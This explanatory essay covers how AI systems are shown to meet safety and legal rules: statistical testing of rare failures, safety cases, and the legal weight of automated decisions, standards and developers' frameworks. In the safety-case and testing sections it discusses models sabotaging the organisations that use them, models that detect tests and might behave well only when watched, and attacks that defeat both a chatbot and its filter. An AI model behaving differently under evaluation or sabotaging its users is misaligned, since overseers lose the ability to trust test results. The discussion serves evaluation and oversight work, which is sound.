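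Levy and Perl use a different shortcut. Their tool makes many slightly altered versions of an image, records how close the network comes to a wrong answer on each, and fits a bell curve to the results. The tail of the curve gives the estimated failure rate. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where researchers could calculate the exact rate, the estimates were within one percentage point. But their automatic braking example, which they present only as a proof of concept, allows one failure in a billion hours. An error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than one in a billion, so the comparison is little help in judging estimates of such rare failures.

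These methods help identify which rare failures deserve attention. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) used one to estimate how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources. For a disaster that would be unacceptable even once, though, testers have to combine the results of these methods with other evidence.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The writer of a safety case states a main claim, such as "this chatbot is very unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon", divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and reasoning for each.

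A safety case can use ordinary tests to support a claim that a risk is very small. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous help in at most one of 1,000 attempts, and a separate filter misses at most one in 1,000 dangerous replies. If the two fail independently, a dangerous reply gets through at most once in a million attempts, and the provider can check each part with about 3,000 tests. With 95 percent confidence in each part, the combined confidence could be as low as 90 percent. But a prompt written in code might defeat both safeguards. If the filter misses half of the chatbot's dangerous replies, the combined rate could be as high as one in 2,000. The safety case therefore has to show that the safeguards fail for different reasons, and the best evidence comes from testing them together against people who are trying to defeat both.

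Frontier developers began to adopt safety cases in their safety policies. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to "develop an affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind's framework also includes safety cases, according to Feakins and colleagues.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, shows what such an argument looks like in practice. It considers whether Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, might sabotage the organisations that use it. The argument rests on four claims:

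- Experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trained this one give little reason to expect dangerous goals.
- Anthropic's assessment found no such goals.
- The model could not have undermined that assessment.
- The model has limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, or to carry out long tasks.

Anthropic adds evidence about monitoring and security, then considers eight ways sabotage could happen. It rates the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". The most important claim is that the model could not have undermined the assessment, because the assessment would be useless if the model could have done so. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) applied a similar structure to Claude Mythos Preview in April. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that the company's August report also covered two internal models.

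Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI tend to start too late. Developers argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers instead base the safety case on decisions they made throughout design, and they keep updating it until the aircraft is retired. Anthropic partly addresses this objection by examining training as well as test results in its reports. But a verbal rating such as "very low" is hard to check, because nobody can say what observation would contradict it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

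### When real use differs from the test

A passed test supports a claim about the population of questions the tester sampled, and that population can change even if the chatbot doesn't. Suppose the chatbot gives harmful replies to 1 percent of questions about medicines and 0.05 percent of all others. If 2 percent of questions concern medicines, the overall rate is 0.069 percent and the chatbot is within its limit. If a pharmacy chain adopts it and the share of medicine questions rises to 10 percent, the overall rate becomes 0.145 percent.

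Attackers change the population deliberately. Suppose a trick gets a harmful reply half the time, but only one user in 10,000 knows it. The trick adds 0.005 percentage points to the failure rate. If someone posts it online and one user in 100 tries it, it adds 0.5 points, five times the limit. Random sampling is a poor way to find such tricks in advance, so providers also need to have people attack the system on purpose and to test again when new attacks appear.

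A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for UK AISI, reported that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents were weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one UK AISI test, a pre-release model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

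In the worst case, a chatbot would behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of 3,000 trials, only the other 120 would provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. Passing all 120 would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.5 percent, which is 25 times the limit. Running more trials of the same kind would be slow, because the tester would need about 75,000 to get 2,995 useful ones.

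That calculation probably overstates the problem for most systems. A model can suspect it is in a test without behaving differently, and the 96 percent comes from a single alignment test, not a sample of everyday questions. But a clean record can't show whether a model behaves well generally or only when it suspects a test. A tester can compare the model's behaviour when its suspicion is higher and lower, or make the test more like real use. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, for example, simulates the work a model might do inside an AI company. The provider can also check a random sample of real conversations after release, with suitable privacy protection, though by then users are exposed to any failures.

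### What a passed test and a proof each establish

If the chatbot passes, the provider can say that its rate of harmful replies in the sampled population is below 0.1 percent, according to a test that passes a chatbot at or over the limit at most 5 percent of the time. This does not mean the chatbot has a 95 percent probability of complying, because that probability also depends on how many bad systems providers submit. Suppose 100 providers take the simple test, 90 with chatbots just over the limit and ten with chatbots that have a failure rate of 0.01 percent. On average, between four and five of the bad chatbots and about seven of the good ones will pass, so more than a third of those that pass will be over the limit.

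| | Passed test | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Failures are rarer than the limit | No failure occurs in any situation the model allows |
| What it depends on | A representative sample, independent trials and an accurate grader | An accurate model of the system and its surroundings |
| What remains possible | Failures below the limit, and a false pass | Failures outside the model or the specification |
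| Access needed | The system's replies | Usually its code or internal values |

A proof makes a stronger claim than a test, but about a narrower subject. For example, engineers could prove that the chatbot's software never shows a reply before the filter has checked it, whatever the user types. They can't prove that the filter recognises every harmful reply, but they can test how often it misses one. In a safety case, the provider can use the proof to rule out one way of bypassing the filter, and the test to estimate an upper limit on how often the filter fails on prompts like those in the sample.

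## Who decides what the rule means and whether it is met

A provider whose chatbot passes a test has evidence about the chatbot, but a regulator or court may not have to accept that evidence. Whether they must depends on who wrote the binding text, who wrote the code or test, who can overrule the result and what legal effect a pass has.

| Setting | Who writes the binding text | Who writes the code or test | Who can overrule it | Legal effect of a pass |
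|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and benefits | The legislature | The agency or its contractors | Tribunals and courts | None of its own, though people usually act on the output until someone challenges it |
| High-risk AI in the EU | The EU's legislature | European standards bodies; the Commission, if it adopts common specifications | National authorities, the Commission and the courts | A presumption of conformity, if the Commission has cited the standard |
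| General-purpose models in the EU | The EU's legislature | Independent experts, in a code of practice; providers | The Commission and the EU's courts | Evidence of compliance, without a presumption |
| Developers' own safety frameworks | The developer, under state laws that require it to follow what it publishes | The developer and evaluators it admits | The developer; a state attorney general, if the developer breaks the state's law | Usually none |
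| Engineering proofs | Whoever sets the requirement, such as a customer or regulator | Engineers | Nobody, on whether a proof is valid; the customer, regulator or a court, on whether it proves the right thing | Whatever a contract or regulation gives it |

### When an automated output counts as a decision

An agency's program normally has no legal force. If the program calculates a benefit of $500 and the statute provides $600, the agency owes $600. But someone has to notice the error and bring a case, so courts often correct these errors late, as with Robodebt. The court also needs the power to review what is being challenged, and Australia's main judicial review statute covers "decisions".

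The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows how much can depend on that word. In 2014 Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. An officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system then produced and sent a letter, which the officer had not read, stating that the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, "inclusive" of interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later wrote that it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived only part of the interest.

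Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not decide again. All three appeal judges thought the letter, read naturally, meant that the lump sum would settle the whole debt, which would have saved him about $318,000. Two of them still ruled against him because, in their view, a decision to waive interest requires an official to reach a conclusion and express it, and this officer had reached none. The officer had wrongly believed that a waiver of this size needed a more senior official.

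The third judge, Duncan Kerr, compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong and the official signs without checking. Kerr thought an agency should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer had meant. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted this because agencies now automate so much. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal.

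The case does not settle the status of fully automated outputs, because an officer was involved and had intended to say something else. But under the majority's reasoning, an agency could argue that there is no decision to review when a program cancels a payment, because the program has no mental process. Parliament can prevent this by legislating that a program's output counts as an official's decision, as Australia's business-names law does. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, argues for a more flexible meaning of "decision". The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, holding that an automatically calculated credit score can itself be a decision under data protection law if a lender relies heavily on it.

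### The algorithm as an administrative rule

Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, examined the program rather than the official's state of mind. In 2015 the education ministry used software to assign newly hired teachers to posts. The software sent some experienced teachers to areas they had never requested, hundreds of kilometres from home, while giving colleagues with fewer qualifications the places they wanted.

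The court ruled for the teachers in April 2019 because nobody could tell how the ministry's software had assigned the posts. According to a case note by Fasano, in *Le decisioni automatizzate nella pubblica amministrazione*, the court treated the algorithm as a general administrative rule that people make and a machine merely applies. The administration therefore has to disclose who wrote the rule, how they developed it, and what priorities and data it uses. It must also explain the technical formula by translating it back into the legal rule behind it, and a judge must be able to review whether that rule is logical and reasonable.

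The court did welcome algorithms for standardised procedures with verifiable facts and no discretion, as Galetta and Pinotti (2023) explain in *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration*. In a second ruling that December, the court added that an administration has to demonstrate that its software matches the law, not simply assert it (Carloni, 2024). A traceability record and a set of lawyers' test cases would be a good start towards demonstrating this for an encoding.

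This approach suits encodings better than the Australian majority's does, because the usual fault in an encoding is a faulty rule that the program applies to everyone, and the people affected can challenge that rule directly. It suits machine learning less well, because the teachers' software followed if-then rules that someone could have explained, whereas Carloni doubts that full disclosure is always possible for systems that learn from data. Italy has since passed Law 132 of 2025 on AI. Iorio (2026) reads it alongside the court's rulings and stresses human oversight of automated decisions.

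### Whether official code should have legal force

Some governments are considering giving code a more formal status. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) defines "Law as Code" as a state-authorised, executable version of the law in force, which governments would provide as shared public infrastructure and keep linked to the legal text. Any such scheme needs a rule for when the code conflicts with the text.

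Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes concluded in a New Zealand study that the text should prevail. According to the New Zealand Law Foundation's summary, *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021), they feared that enacting code would weaken the courts and give the executive too much power. They still wanted officials to use coded models when redrafting the country's main planning statute, and they wanted parliament to give clearer guidance on when an automated system is reliable enough to apply the law.

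Diver explains how enacted code could weaken the courts. Suppose a legislature enacts benefits rules as code, and a case arises that the code does not cover. A judge fills the gap with a written judgment, and a programmer, probably in the executive, turns the judgment into code. That programmer has to interpret the judgment, so the executive ends up deciding what the court meant. Diver therefore argues that code should never have legal effect.

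But people can still treat code as the law even if it has no legal effect. The legal scholar Andrew Le Sueur, whom Diver quotes, argues that the app "will regulate the legal relationship between citizen and state" and should be under democratic control. Suppose the Commission published a calculator for the incident deadlines in Article 73 of the AI Act, and it returned two days for an incident that both kills someone and destroys a substation. Most providers would report within two days, so a court might never have to decide whether the law allows ten. A disclaimer would change little. The Commission could help more by publishing the reading it chose, the alternatives and the test cases, and by giving people a way to dispute them.

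Crawford (2025) defends official code in *Rules as code, the rule of law* by pointing out that much legislation is already too complex for most people to reason with in the way legal theorists imagine. This is a good argument for publishing code, since the realistic alternative for many people is a private company's version or none, but it is a less persuasive argument for making the code binding.

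A compromise would let people rely on official code against the state without being bound by it. Someone who followed the calculator would be safe from penalties even if a court later read the statute more strictly, and someone owed more under the statute could still claim it. Similar protection for official letters would have helped Pintarich. The state would then bear the cost of its own coding errors, which would give it a reason to test the code more carefully.

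### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

For high-risk AI, the EU gives limited legal force to technical documents that it does not write. The process has several steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for a standard that covers particular requirements of the AI Act.
2. Their joint committee on AI, whose experts come from industry, academia and civil society, drafts it. Commission officials attend but do not draft.
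3. After the standards bodies publish it, the Commission checks whether it reflects the law.
4. If it does, the Commission cites it in the *Official Journal*, where the EU publishes its laws.

From then on, under Article 40 of the Act, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that the system does not conform. The standard remains voluntary, and a provider can prove compliance in another way, but this usually means more work and legal risk.

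EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard to complete these steps. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, effective 14 October 2026. The standards on risk management (prEN 18228) and on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) were still drafts when EN 18286 came out, and a provider that follows a draft gets no presumption of conformity.

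The benefit to a provider of following EN 18286 is less clear. The European Commission's standardisation request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. A provider should therefore check the citing decision, and the annex that maps the standard to the Act, before assuming that the burden of proof has shifted. Since the standard concerns how an organisation is run, a provider could follow it and still sell an inaccurate system.

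If the standards bodies refuse a request, deliver late or neglect fundamental rights, Article 41 lets the Commission write *common specifications* itself. Following these also creates a presumption of conformity. They are harder to depart from than a standard, because a provider that does so has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

Neither presumption is a complete defence. Under Article 82, a national authority can require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A compliance predicate that returns "true" based on a cited standard should therefore be labelled "presumed to conform".

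### Private bodies and fundamental rights

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, and critics object that they will settle questions about people's rights. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, that much of its real rule-making would happen in standardisation. For example, a standard on bias in hiring software might have to settle how much more often the software may wrongly reject women than men, which is as much a political question as a technical one. Most charities, unlike companies, cannot pay staff to attend the years of meetings where standards are written.

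Two rulings by the Court of Justice have brought harmonised standards closer to ordinary law. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose from a youth centre in Dublin whose floors cracked because the stone beneath them contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The court held that a harmonised standard cited in the *Official Journal* is part of EU law, so the court can interpret it. It also held that the presumption of conformity with EU rules did not decide whether the stone was of good enough quality under Irish sales law, so a customer can still sue over a product that is presumed to conform.

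In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups asked the European Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused because of copyright. The court ruled for the groups. In a later decision on other standards, the Commission acknowledged that the ruling recognised an overriding public interest in disclosure (European Commission, 2024). The ruling helps people find out what a standard requires, but does not give them a say in drafting it.

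Defenders of the system reply that legislators do not know how to measure robustness and that a committee of engineers can revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law. Consumers also have some representation. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC reports that its experts worked on EN 18286 from the beginning. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to it.

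Engineers' expertise is a convincing reason to let them decide how to measure an error rate, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how large a difference in that rate between men and women is acceptable. The committee could therefore define the measure while a publicly accountable body sets the threshold, much as Levy and Perl propose for failure rates.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

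The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a weaker status than a cited standard. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission and the member states endorsed it in August 2025. A provider that signs the code can use it as evidence of compliance with the Act, but according to the Commission, the code does not carry a presumption of conformity. A provider that has not signed must show compliance by other means and can expect more questions. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

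Only the Commission can enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can order changes and impose fines, and a provider can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The experts who drafted the code have no power to decide whether a signatory has followed it.

### Developers' own rules and embedded evaluators

Frontier developers also write safety frameworks, which set out when they will add safeguards or hold back a model, and behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They interpret these documents themselves and can change them.

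State law makes some of the promises in a safety framework enforceable. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer does not follow its published framework. The developer can amend the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A predicate for "follows its own framework" must therefore record which version applied on each day, and a true result may mean only that the developer kept a weak promise. No comparable statute covers behaviour specifications, though a company that advertises one and ignores it might break consumer protection law.

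Outside evaluators have had closer access to two of the developers since autumn 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

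Anthropic likens the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is fair for access but not for power, because bank examiners report to a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR can publish a finding that a model is unsafe, but it cannot stop the company from using or releasing the model, and its access depends on the company's consent. Publication still puts pressure on a developer and gives regulators and courts evidence they would otherwise struggle to get.

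Three proposals in the US Congress would give the federal government some of the missing power. None is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
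- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

If any of them passed, the developer would no longer have the final say on whether its model is safe enough to release. None would override stronger state laws.

### What a proof checker settles

If a proof checker such as Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the premises (barring bugs in the checker), and a judge who disagreed would be mistaken. The kernel checks nothing else, including whether the premises are true. It would accept a proof that a car always keeps the safe distance whether the engineer had assumed braking of 8 m/s² or 80 m/s², although no ordinary car can brake at 80 m/s².

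Someone with authority over the requirement therefore has to approve the specification and the environment model. In civil aviation, the manufacturer and the regulator agree early in a project on which rules apply to the aircraft and how the manufacturer will show compliance. AI developers could likewise get a specification approved before starting months of work, which would prevent a later dispute over whether they had proved the right thing. Someone with that authority also has to approve the failure rate that a statistical test allows. A statistician can settle whether 2,995 trials without a harmful reply support a limit of 0.1 percent, but has no special authority to decide that this rate is acceptable.

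### What an affected person can do

Someone whose benefit is wrong because of a coding error can usually ask the agency to review the decision and then appeal to a tribunal. A successful appeal may correct only that person's case and leave the program unchanged. To change the program, claimants usually need a test case, a class action or an ombudsman's investigation. They first have to know that a program was involved, and Galetta and Pinotti estimate that Italian administrations mostly don't tell people when they use one. Seeing the algorithm as well as its result lets claimants compare the program with the law. In 2017 a court in Rome recognised a right of access to the algorithm behind a round of teacher transfers.

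A job applicant in the EU who is wrongly rejected by screening software will be able to ask the employer to explain the software's role, and to complain to the national authority. These rights will matter mainly from December 2027, when the high-risk duties for hiring systems begin. Until then, the applicant can rely on discrimination law and on data protection law, which already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. The authority may fine the provider or order corrections, but an applicant who wants compensation normally has to sue. Individuals cannot formally object to a harmonised standard, but an applicant who sues can ask the national court to refer a question about the standard to the Court of Justice, as happened in *James Elliott*.

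People harmed by a general-purpose model have fewer legal options. The AI Act gives companies that build on a model a specific right to complain to the Commission about its provider, but an ordinary user cannot force an investigation. Under California's frontier AI law, only the attorney general can seek penalties against a developer that violates its own safety framework. A user can still sue for negligence or product liability, and the SAFE AI Act's liability rule might make some of these claims easier to win.

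Someone injured by a product that engineers had tested or proved safe would also claim mainly under product liability law. The EU's new product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases it can presume that the product was defective. Suppose a robot arm strikes a worker after its controller has cut the power in time, as the engineers proved it would. It may be enough for the worker to show that the arm kept swinging and that the specification covered only the power supply; the worker does not have to find a mistake in the proof.
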